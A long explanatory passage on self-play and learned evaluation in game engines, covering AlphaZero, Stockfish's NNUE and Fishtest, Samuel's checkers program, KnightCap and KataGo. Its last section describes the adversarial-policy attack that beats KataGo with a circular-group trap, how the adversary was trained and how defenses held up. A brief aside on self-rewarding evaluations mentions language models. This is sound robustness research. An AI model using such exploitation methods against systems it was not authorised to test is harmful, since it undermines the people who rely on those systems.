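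### How much did dropping human games help?

In *AlphaGo Zero*, their announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The ratings leave room for other explanations:

| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
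| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |

Much of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero probably came from the network's design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and tested each with the same search. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to the output of the one before, gained over 600 Elo. Combining the policy and value networks into one gained about another 600. The combined network needed less computation, but Silver and colleagues think it improved mainly because learning both tasks together gave it a more general representation of the board. These gains come from one set of tests and may not add up exactly in another, but they did not come from replacing human games with self-play.

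AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same architecture and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started training from human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made input features and playouts. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, so starting from human games did not limit it to human level. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11, close to the 87% that their 327-point rating gap predicts. The human games may account for some of that gap, but so could the features and playouts.

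The human-data control is also limited because DeepMind trained that network once, on a fixed set of human games, while AlphaGo Zero kept generating better games as it improved. The two networks therefore differed in both the source of their games and the number of rounds of training. A cleaner test would start AlphaGo Zero's training loop from the human-trained network, keep everything else the same, and show whether the head start helped, hurt or made no lasting difference. Master came closest to this, and its playing strength was much nearer to AlphaGo Zero's than to AlphaGo Lee's. The repeated cycle of search and training seems to have mattered more than the starting point.

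### Ladders came late

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero greedily captured stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations new to them.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late. A ladder is a chase in which one player threatens to capture a group on every move while the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. A single stone at the far end can decide whether the group escapes. Human players learn this early because a teacher can explain the pattern in a minute. AlphaGo Zero had to learn it from self-play, and a search of 1,600 steps probably seldom follows one line of forced moves far enough to reach the outcome. The program could therefore play sophisticated Go while lacking a beginner's skill. Later Go programs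 had other gaps that opponents could exploit.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to games where draws are possible and where rotating the board changes the position. It also dropped the 400-game test and updated one network continuously. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to generate chess games for training, and after four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the winner of a leading 2016 computer championship.

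In a 100-game chess match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Of its 28 wins, 25 came with White and 3 with Black. In shogi it beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

The conditions of the chess match drew criticism. Both programs had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had searched. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, objected that the fixed time per move made Stockfish's time management useless, that the memory was far too small for so many threads, and that the version used was a year old.

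DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, publishing the results in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored 57%, a lead of about 50 Elo, compared with 64% and about 100 Elo in the first match. The critics were right that the first match measured the gap poorly, but AlphaZero was still clearly stronger.

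The matches compared two complete systems, so they can't show how much of the advantage came from learning the evaluation through self-play. AlphaZero also had a learned policy, a different kind of search and different hardware. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so its network must have been very good at choosing which positions to examine, judging them, or both.

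### Self-play on a single machine

By 2026 this kind of training no longer needed thousands of chips. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network from random weights in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It learned from 3.25 million games. On a scale based on matches against Stockfish 13 with limited search, it reached 1,658 Elo when it chose moves directly and 3,251 with 100,000 search steps per move. (These figures are not comparable with human ratings.)

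A longer search gives better training targets but takes more time, so in one failed experiment Braun trained the network to predict which positions needed a long search and which needed only a short one. With about the same total amount of search, the resulting move probabilities came closer to those of a very deep search. But networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker than those trained with an equal search for every move.

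Braun's explanation is that a short search mostly returns the network's existing preferences. In an easy position, those preferences may already agree with a deep search, so the target is accurate but teaches the network very little. Almost 9% of positions got only an eighth of the normal search but still had full weight in training. As with Deep Thought and Tesauro's backgammon networks, agreement with a better evaluator was a poor guide to playing strength. Here the evaluator was a deeper search by the same program, so the problem isn't specific to human judgment.

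### Piece values under other rules

Shannon's values for the pieces came from centuries of human experience. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used self-play to estimate such values without human games. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine versions with altered rules, then had each program play 10,000 fast games against itself. For each version they fitted the formula

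predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁ × pawn difference + w₂ × knight difference + …)

where tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. Dividing the weights by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns:

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's values, ordinary chess | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
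| Pawns can always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

For ordinary chess, self-play produced nearly the same piece values that beginners learn, so the human values were good estimates for the game people had played. They would be misleading if pawns could move sideways, because the extra mobility makes pawns worth more relative to the other pieces. In that variant, giving up a knight for two pawns loses one point on Shannon's scale but gains 0.2 on the learned scale. AlphaZero often made exchanges of this kind.

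Tomašev and colleagues caution that the values depend on the sample of AlphaZero games, which are longer and less varied than human games. The values are averages over many positions, so they miss the same exceptions as Shannon's formula, such as the drawn bishop and pawn ending.

### Human concepts inside the network

AlphaZero's network contains no labeled terms for material or king safety. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes to test whether the network had learned such concepts anyway. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a concept from the activity inside a network. The researchers fitted a probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of training, using positions from human games, and tested it on new positions. The concepts included the parts of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and 116 more specific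 features, such as whether a player has both bishops.

Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps onward, a probe halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score.

McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluations. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. The implied piece values settled close to the conventional ones after 128,000 steps. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked at sample games and noticed a similar order. He thought the program evaluated material only crudely at 16,000 steps, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

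Some of the largest disagreements between the probe and Stockfish's score came in the middle of exchanges. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's prediction was more favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. These positions are examples of Shannon's half-finished exchange. Stockfish's search plays out the captures before scoring a position, but AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to learn something about what comes next.

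A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses this information to choose moves. The network might instead have learned something that usually occurs alongside the concept. A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Several pawn concepts were hard to predict, possibly because the method penalized formulas that used many parts of the network, and pawns can be spread across the whole board.

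Openings developed differently in AlphaZero's self-play than in human chess. In the earliest recorded human games, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted other openings over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down.

AlphaZero's preferences also depended partly on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four training runs gave about 90% probability to the reply known as the Berlin Defense, while the other two gave it less than 8% and preferred the traditional reply. McGrath and colleagues note little theoretical difference between the two replies, so one program's strong preference is poor evidence that people had been playing the wrong move.

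In the Berlin Defense, human judgment was also better than engines' hand-written rules. Kramnik recalls in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that engines in the 1990s rated the ending it leads to as about one pawn in White's favor. He trusted his own assessment and used the defense successfully against Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. Modern engines rate most of these positions as equal.

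### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that people have already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones by searching AlphaZero's network for simple patterns of activity that corresponded to the plans its search chose. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn it from examples and it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

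The researchers turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would keep attacking on the king's side by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. Its search found that this was the only way to keep the advantage. After studying examples of AlphaZero's choices, all four grandmasters got better at finding its moves in the puzzles.

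According to Schut and colleagues, many of the new ideas combined familiar concepts in ways that went against traditional principles. They suggest that people come to a position with fixed expectations about which concepts matter, while AlphaZero's training imposed none. This fits the evidence from piece values and probes, which showed that the human concepts were largely sound and that AlphaZero differed in how it weighed and combined them. However, the researchers counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer to each puzzle, so the grandmasters' improvement shows that they learned to predict its choices, not that they would win more games.

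## Stockfish: from hand-written rules to a learned evaluation

AlphaZero first beat Stockfish in December 2017, but Stockfish's developers kept their hand-written evaluation until August 2020, when they added a small neural network. The first networks learned from the scores of searches that used the hand-written rules, and Stockfish played much better with them than with the rules. Later networks learned from an engine trained by self-play. Stockfish is free software with a public record of its tests, so outsiders can follow most of this change step by step.

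### The hand-written evaluation at its peak

The hand-written evaluation made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. It added up terms for material, the placement of each piece, pawn structure, mobility, threats, passed pawns, king safety and space. Many terms had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended them according to how many pieces remained. For example, a bonus worth 5 in the middlegame and 15 in the endgame would count as 10 halfway between.

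People thought of the terms, but games helped to set the weights. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the tuning method, SPSA, which plays pairs of games between a version with a slightly higher weight and one with a slightly lower weight. It then applies the rule

new weight = old weight + c × r × (wins − losses)

where c is the size of the shift, r controls how fast the weight changes, and the wins and losses are those of the higher-weight version. If the weight is 50, c is 4, r is 0.02 and the higher version wins one more game than it loses, the new weight is 50.08. The method can also shift many weights at once. Deep Thought's developers had fitted their weights to grandmasters' moves, but SPSA uses only the results of games.

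### How a change gets accepted

Since early 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested changes on Fishtest, a system that Gary Linscott wrote to spread games across volunteers' computers. By June 2018 it had 1,130 testers and 162 developers, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A proposed change normally has to pass a test in which each player gets 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then a second test with six times as much time.

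The new and old versions play each opening twice, swapping colors. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest analyzes the combined result of each pair of games, from two losses to two wins. Analyzing pairs takes far fewer games than analyzing each game separately, partly because an opening that favors White helps each version once.

Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the change. In early 2020, for example, developers used tests that compared a gain of 0 Elo with a gain of 2. As results come in, Fishtest calculates

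LLR = log(probability of the results if the gain is 2 / probability of the results if the gain is 0)

The change passes if this number reaches 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 19, or 95 divided by 5. A change that adds nothing therefore has about a 5% chance of passing, and a change worth 2 Elo has about a 5% chance of failing. For a true gain of g Elo,

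chance of passing ≈ 1 / (1 + 19^(1 − g))

A change that makes Stockfish 1 Elo stronger passes half the time, while one that makes it 1 Elo weaker passes about once in 360 attempts. Fishtest now sets its limits in "normalized Elo", so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many games are drawn.

Changes that simplify the code are held to a looser test because they only need to avoid making Stockfish noticeably weaker. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220927-0554* (2022) records one such change, which passed its first test after 108,048 games with 28,904 wins and 28,763 losses.

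### Most proposed improvements don't help

In the 2019 forum discussion *Stockfish patches*, Michel Van den Bergh described an estimate of the true effects of about 6,000 proposed changes to Stockfish. A normal distribution with a mean of −1.013 Elo and a standard deviation of 1.101 fitted the test results well. Under that distribution, about 82% of the changes did not make the engine stronger, and only about one in 300 added 2 Elo or more.

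This differs from the failure rate because some useful changes fail and some useless ones pass. Under this distribution, about 5% of the proposals would pass the 0-versus-2 test above once, and 2% to 3% would pass it twice in a row. Most of the proposals came from programmers rather than chess masters, and many concerned the search. But the people who proposed them knew the engine well and presumably expected most of them to help.

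Some of the ideas sound like good chess advice. Shortly before releasing Stockfish 11 in January 2020, the developers added a bonus for a king that advances into enemy territory, then removed it within weeks. In December 2018, they had removed a bonus for attacking overloaded pieces, which have too many things to defend. The estimated change in testing was just 0.06 Elo. A new bonus for squares protected by two pawns was worth almost 4 Elo in testing.

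Even game results become misleading when developers keep only the changes that score well. A contributor to *Stockfish patches* added up the estimated gains of the changes accepted in December 2018 and January 2019 and got about 42 Elo. In June and July 2019, after several more months of accepted changes, matches against the December release showed a total gain of only about 24 Elo. Changes that get lucky in testing are more likely to pass, as Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* explains. Accepted changes may also suit the particular openings used in the test. *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020) reports that the developers undid five accepted changes after a larger test suggested that Stockfish had become weaker.

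Fishtest addresses this by collecting fresh results and usually limiting developers to four or five attempts at an idea. In *@Discord guys* (smatovic, 2024), the Stockfish contributor Michael Chaly wrote that "intuition is nothing, statistics are everything", then added that developers still need intuition to come up with sensible ideas. Developers have also started to get ideas from language models. In *YATT*, a developer reports that of roughly 500 model-written changes, a few passed the short test and eventually one passed the long test.

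### A network fast enough for deep search

AlphaZero's network was too slow for Stockfish, whose search examines millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor. The solution came from shogi, where fitting millions of weights had already proved valuable in Bonanza. In 2018, Yu Nasu designed NNUE, named for the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network", for shogi programs. Hisayori Noda, known online as Nodchip, brought it to Stockfish in 2019, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

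The first Stockfish networks received the positions of the pieces, not concepts such as king safety or passed pawns. Each input recorded whether a particular kind of piece stood on one square while a particular king stood on another. With 64 king squares, 64 piece squares and 10 kinds of piece other than kings, there were 40,960 inputs for each side's king. At most 30 were active at once, because a position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

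The first layer adds together lists of 256 weights, one list for each active input. With 30 pieces, computing these sums from scratch takes 30 × 256, or 7,680, additions for each king. But when a knight moves, only two inputs change, so the program subtracts the 256 weights for the old square and adds the 256 for the new one, which takes 512 operations. When a king moves, the program has to redo that king's half of the calculation from scratch, but most moves in a search are not king moves. The remaining layers are small enough to recalculate every time.

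Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that turning this shortcut off in a 2023 version reduced speed from 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million and lost about 68 Elo. Even with the shortcut, Stockfish gave up a lot of search speed for a better evaluation. The last version with only the hand-written evaluation examined 2.30 million positions per second on the same model of processor, although that test used a different position.

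### How much strength the network added

On August 6, 2020, the developers merged the network into Stockfish. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* compares it with the hand-written evaluation in two tests. In 60,000 short games on a single processor thread, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo. In 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight threads, it gained 89 Elo. Both sides had the same amount of time, so these gains already account for the network being slower to run.

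*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's rating gains into efficiency gains with the formula exp(Elo gain / 143). By this formula, a gain of 93 Elo is equivalent to making the program about 1.9 times faster.

Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out in September 2020. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) lists reported gains of about 45 to 50 Elo for each of the three previous releases. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives an estimated gain of about 130 for Stockfish 12. Ratings from the Computer Chess Index (2026) put it ahead of Stockfish 11 by 168 points in the index's shortest games, 105 in longer ones and 90 in the longest. One possible reason the gap narrows is that a deeper search corrects more of the old evaluation's mistakes, but longer games between strong engines also end in more draws,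 which shrinks any rating gap. The release included other improvements, so the August tests better measure the network's contribution.

### Where the labels came from

Training the network required a target score for each position. The August announcement describes the training data as evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". In the first round of training, Stockfish searched each position using its hand-written evaluation and recorded the score. The network then learned to predict that score without searching. Once a network was good enough, its trainers could use it in the searches in place of the hand-written evaluation and train another network on the new scores.

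A network trained on search scores can become more accurate than the evaluation used in that search. For example, in Shannon's half-finished queen exchange, a search plays out the recapture and returns a score near zero, so the network learns to give such positions a similar score despite White's temporary lead. When Stockfish searches with this network, it starts from more accurate evaluations and can correct errors that lie further ahead. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned move probabilities from its own search.

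The teacher's errors can also survive. In the drawn bishop and pawn ending, a search of moderate depth would still return a large lead for White, and a network trained on that label would learn the mistake. The training software could reduce this problem by mixing in the result of the game the position came from:

target = λ × (expected result according to the search) + (1 − λ) × (actual result)

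If the search expects White to score 0.9, the game ends in a draw (0.5) and λ is 0.75, the target is 0.8, so the real result corrects only part of the search's error.

From 2021, Stockfish's training labels increasingly came from Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that volunteers trained through self-play using AlphaZero's published method. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Leela team supplied billions of positions for Stockfish 14.

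| Release | Evaluation | Main source of training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11, January 2020 | Hand-written | None; game results tuned the weights |
| Stockfish 12, September 2020 | Network, with hand-written rules in lopsided positions | Stockfish's own searches, at first with the hand-written rules |
| Stockfish 14, July 2021 | As in Stockfish 12, with a new network design | Billions of positions from Leela |
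| Stockfish 18, January 2026 | Networks only | Over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations |
| Stockfish 19, 2026 | One network | Hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network |

Stockfish's tests put version 14 roughly 70 Elo ahead of version 13. Leela's labels may have been better than those from Stockfish's own searches, but the developers also introduced a new network design and new training software in the same release, and used far more positions than before. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from replacing labels that traced back to human rules.

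Stockfish's development combined human judgment with self-play. People wrote the original evaluation by hand, but developers kept or rejected its terms according to the results of games between versions of the engine. Searching with this evaluation produced better training labels than the evaluation alone. The first networks learned from these human-derived labels and became stronger than the hand-written evaluation.

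The August tests don't separate the reasons for this improvement. The network could represent combinations of pieces that the hand-written terms missed, and its labels contained information from search. Training the same network on scores from the hand-written evaluation, without search, would show how much the search contributed.

Human knowledge also returned, this time in the choice of network inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Threats and pawn structure had been part of the hand-written evaluation, where people also decided how they should affect the score. In the new networks, people still choose the inputs, but training determines how they affect the score. Tesauro's best backgammon networks had combined hand-made features with self-play in the same way.

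### Removing the hand-written evaluation

The hand-written rules kept a small role after Stockfish added the network. On the day of the merge, the developers limited the network to positions with fairly balanced material (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, 2020). When one side was far ahead in material, the hand-written evaluation was faster and usually good enough.

In July 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* says that they had kept the code partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but it had not, and they no longer wanted to maintain so much code for so little benefit. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the version without it was 1.7 to 2.4 Elo weaker. The project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo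 behind the network. Deleting it made a much smaller difference because Stockfish by then used it only in nearly decided positions.

Some users objected to the removal of the classical evaluation. One commenter in *About removal of classical evaluation* argued that the change would have failed the project's normal test for simplifications and that the maintainers had overruled the test. The tests do show a small but real loss in playing strength, so the decision involved other considerations too. A contributor to *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) called the removal a judgment call and thought the amount of code involved made it reasonable.

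Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the hand-written rules. It used a second, smaller network for positions that looked easy to decide. According to one reply in the discussion of the removal, this network did the old evaluation's job and was worth more Elo.

### Where engines stand in 2026

Stockfish remains the strongest engine in major competitions. The developers report that Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to another 44. These figures depend heavily on the openings used in testing. In the longer test in *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo from openings that favor one side, but by only 72 from more balanced ones, where most pairs of games ended level.

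Endings give an independent check on how well engines judge positions, because tablebases list the correct result for every position with up to six pieces. Using these tables added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11, but only 7 to Stockfish 12, 3 to Stockfish 15, and nothing measurable to Stockfish 17.1. Stockfish now seems to lose very few points through mistakes in these endings, at least against a copy of itself.

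Engines have more trouble with fortresses, positions in which the weaker side sets up a defense that the stronger side can't break, sometimes even with an extra rook. As in the bishop and pawn ending, a deeper search doesn't quickly reveal the draw. Tablebases also don't cover fortresses with many pieces.

*Stockfish NNUE* describes a partial remedy in which the engine moves its evaluation towards zero as the game approaches fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This helps only after many moves without progress, and by then the engine may already have exchanged a winning position for a fortress.

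The Stockfish 18 developers also improved a technique that adjusts the network's evaluations during a search. If deeper searches keep producing lower scores than the network did for a certain kind of position, Stockfish lowers its estimates for similar positions. The developers report that this and other search changes make it evaluate fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions did, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

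Stockfish 19 dropped the smaller network because it had performed poorly in some positions. The release notes don't identify them, but fortresses would be an obvious risk for a network used in positions that look easy to decide.

Fishtest is poorly suited to finding such errors. Suppose a fortress matters in one game in a thousand, and a fix turns each of those losses into a draw. The average score rises by 0.0005, or about a third of an Elo point. A change that small would pass the 0-versus-2 test only about 13% of the time. Game results are correct labels, but averaging them can hide a serious error that rarely affects a game.

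## Samuel's checkers program, KnightCap and KataGo: when self-play misjudges

Self-play can also leave an engine with serious errors, including some that a beginner would avoid. Three programs show how this happens: Arthur Samuel's checkers player from the 1950s, the chess program KnightCap from the 1990s, and KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level.

### Checkers: scores that only had to agree

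*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by Samuel, a researcher at IBM, described a program that improved by playing against itself. Its evaluation function added up 16 weighted terms, such as mobility and control of the center, plus a term for being ahead in pieces. The program chose the 16 terms from a list of 38 and gradually replaced the ones that seemed useless.

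Two versions played each other. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha changed its weights as it played:

1. Alpha scored the current position directly from its terms.
2. After both sides had moved, Alpha searched a few moves ahead from the new position and took the score that the search returned.
3. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so Alpha shifted weight towards the terms that had favored its side. If the new score was lower, it did the opposite.

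When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes could no longer improve the weights.

TD-Gammon later learned in a similar way, but its last estimate in each game had to match the actual result. Samuel's program mainly adjusted its scores to agree with its own later scores. In a footnote, Samuel admits that an evaluation could do this perfectly while containing no information about who is winning. Suppose it simply counts the squares on the board. The score is the same before and after every move, so there is never a difference to correct. (The same danger arises for language models that reward themselves.)

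To prevent this, Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage, so the other terms had to help predict gains and losses of pieces. He regarded the piece-advantage term as part of the program's instructions, because it defined the task. If its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and learn to get better at losing its pieces. A human judgment about what counts as progress therefore kept self-play training the program for the real game. Training on game results makes that judgment unnecessary, because an evaluation that gives every position a 50% chance of winning is wrong at the end of every decisive game.

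Learning was unstable at first. Over 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with the opposite sign. One cause was that when its opponent, Beta, blundered, Alpha's score rose and Alpha credited whichever terms had favored its side. Samuel made the corrections smaller after a rise in score, introduced new terms less often and made several other changes. In the next 28 games the weights were much steadier, and Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Fairly good amateurs had found the earlier version tricky but beatable. After 28 games, the program still could not win a basic ending with two kings against one.

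### Checkers: learning from master games

Samuel next tried expert records. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes training on about 250,000 positions from master games, most of which ended in draws. In games that someone won, the program learned only from the winner's moves. It processed 300 to 600 recorded moves a minute, compared with about one move a minute when learning from actual play. It also trained on good positions from the start, because after each comparison it followed the master's move rather than its own.

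Samuel measured agreement with the masters as

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

where L is the number of alternatives the program scored below the master's move and H is the number it scored equal or higher. The weighted sum leveled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves. A second method used tables that stored a separate value for each combination of several features, and it reached 0.48. These figures mean that the weighted sum placed 63% of the alternatives below the master's move, and the tables placed 74% below it.

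Both methods learned from the same records, so the improvement came from a richer evaluation function rather than the source of the data. Bonanza's detailed features brought a similar improvement in shogi. The agreement scores don't show whether training on master games produced a stronger player than self-play did. In 1965, a version with weights fitted to about 150,000 master moves lost all four of its games by mail to the world champion, W. F. Hellman, and drew one hurried game in person.

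The expert records had gaps too. Even after 100,000 positions, some combinations of features had never appeared, so the tables had no values for them. Samuel thought such combinations would also be rare in play, but the program's search examined many positions that no master would have allowed. The program played somewhat erratically until it had learned from a fairly large number of games, and Samuel had to fill the gaps with estimates from similar entries.

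### KnightCap: 600 games against itself

*KnightCap* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 1998) adapted TD-Gammon's learning method to chess, where a program has to search several moves ahead to notice captures. It corrected the evaluation of the position at the end of the best line found by each search, rather than the position on the board. That final position supplied the search's score, so the weights of its features were the ones that needed adjusting.

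The researchers set every weight to zero except the piece values and let the program play on a free internet chess server. Over three days and 308 games against people and other programs, its rating rose from about 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master. A companion paper, *TDLeaf(λ)*, gives the final rating as 2110, which is within the margin of error of about 50 points. Two repeat runs reached a similar level.

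A second copy started with the same weights and played 600 games against itself. In a 100-game match, the version trained online beat it by 89 points to 11, a gap of about 360 Elo. If the server's ratings carried over to this match, the self-play version would be rated about 1790, so it had probably learned something, but far less than the version trained online.

Baxter and colleagues explain that a deterministic program tends to play similar games against itself, whereas dice varied TD-Gammon's games. KnightCap's self-play games were also unlike the ones it would face later. With only piece values in its evaluation, the program made no short-term tactical mistakes but had no positional knowledge, and no human at its level plays like that. Stronger opponents online kept leading it into positions it misjudged, and learning from those losses corrected its evaluation.

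The people on the server served only as opponents. They did not tell KnightCap which positions were good, and it was not trained to copy their moves. Its training targets came from its own later evaluations and the results of the games, so other programs could also serve as opponents. The researchers limited what it learned from an opponent's mistakes. If its score rose after a move it had not predicted, the program ignored the rise, because the opponent might have blundered. Samuel had handled the same problem similarly.

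The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the online opponents also played differently from KnightCap and got stronger as KnightCap's rating rose. Baxter and colleagues mention Beal and Smith, whose program chose some of its self-play moves at random and learned sensible piece values within 2,000 games. Beal and Smith did not compare it with a program trained online. AlphaZero later became much stronger than any human through self-play, using many more games.

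The starting weights mattered as well. When the researchers set every weight, including the piece values, to the value of a pawn, KnightCap gained only about 300 points in more than 1,000 online games. Some hand-set weights were also hard to learn from play, such as a large bonus for a pawn the opponent cannot stop, because such pawns rarely appeared in the training positions.

### KataGo and the circular group

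KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does, with some additions designed for Go. A match against Shin Jinseo, the top human player, shows its strength in ordinary play. According to Lantz, in *go lives*, Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start, and won two of the three games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo:

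1. The adversary started with random weights and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn.
2. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
3. The researchers trained it only on the positions where it was the adversary's turn, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
4. Each time it won often enough, it faced a later version of KataGo or one that searched more.

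The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Two passes end the game, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a few stray stones in KataGo's territory kept it from scoring the points there. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead and leads KataGo to surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

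This adversary is a poor Go player. On a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, and an author who was new to the game beat it. Yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo. In those games KataGo used 4,096 search steps, or visits, per move, which is enough for it to play better than any human. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

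Wu suspects that KataGo's network passes information around the ring without detecting when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties (the empty points next to the group) several times and rate the group as very safe. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this idea. They broke the ring by changing the color of one stone, without affecting which groups could survive or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

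More search helped KataGo but did not fully solve the problem. KataGo found a winning move with 500,000 visits in eight of ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win with 1,600. But an adversary trained against deeper search learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from that adversary's games against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move when given a billion.

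People can use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Others used the same idea to beat several Go programs.

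### Defenses that stopped only the known attack

From December 2022, Wu started about one in 1,250 of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

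Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one of the two others, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, to test whether KataGo's design caused the problem.

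| Defense | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |
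| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

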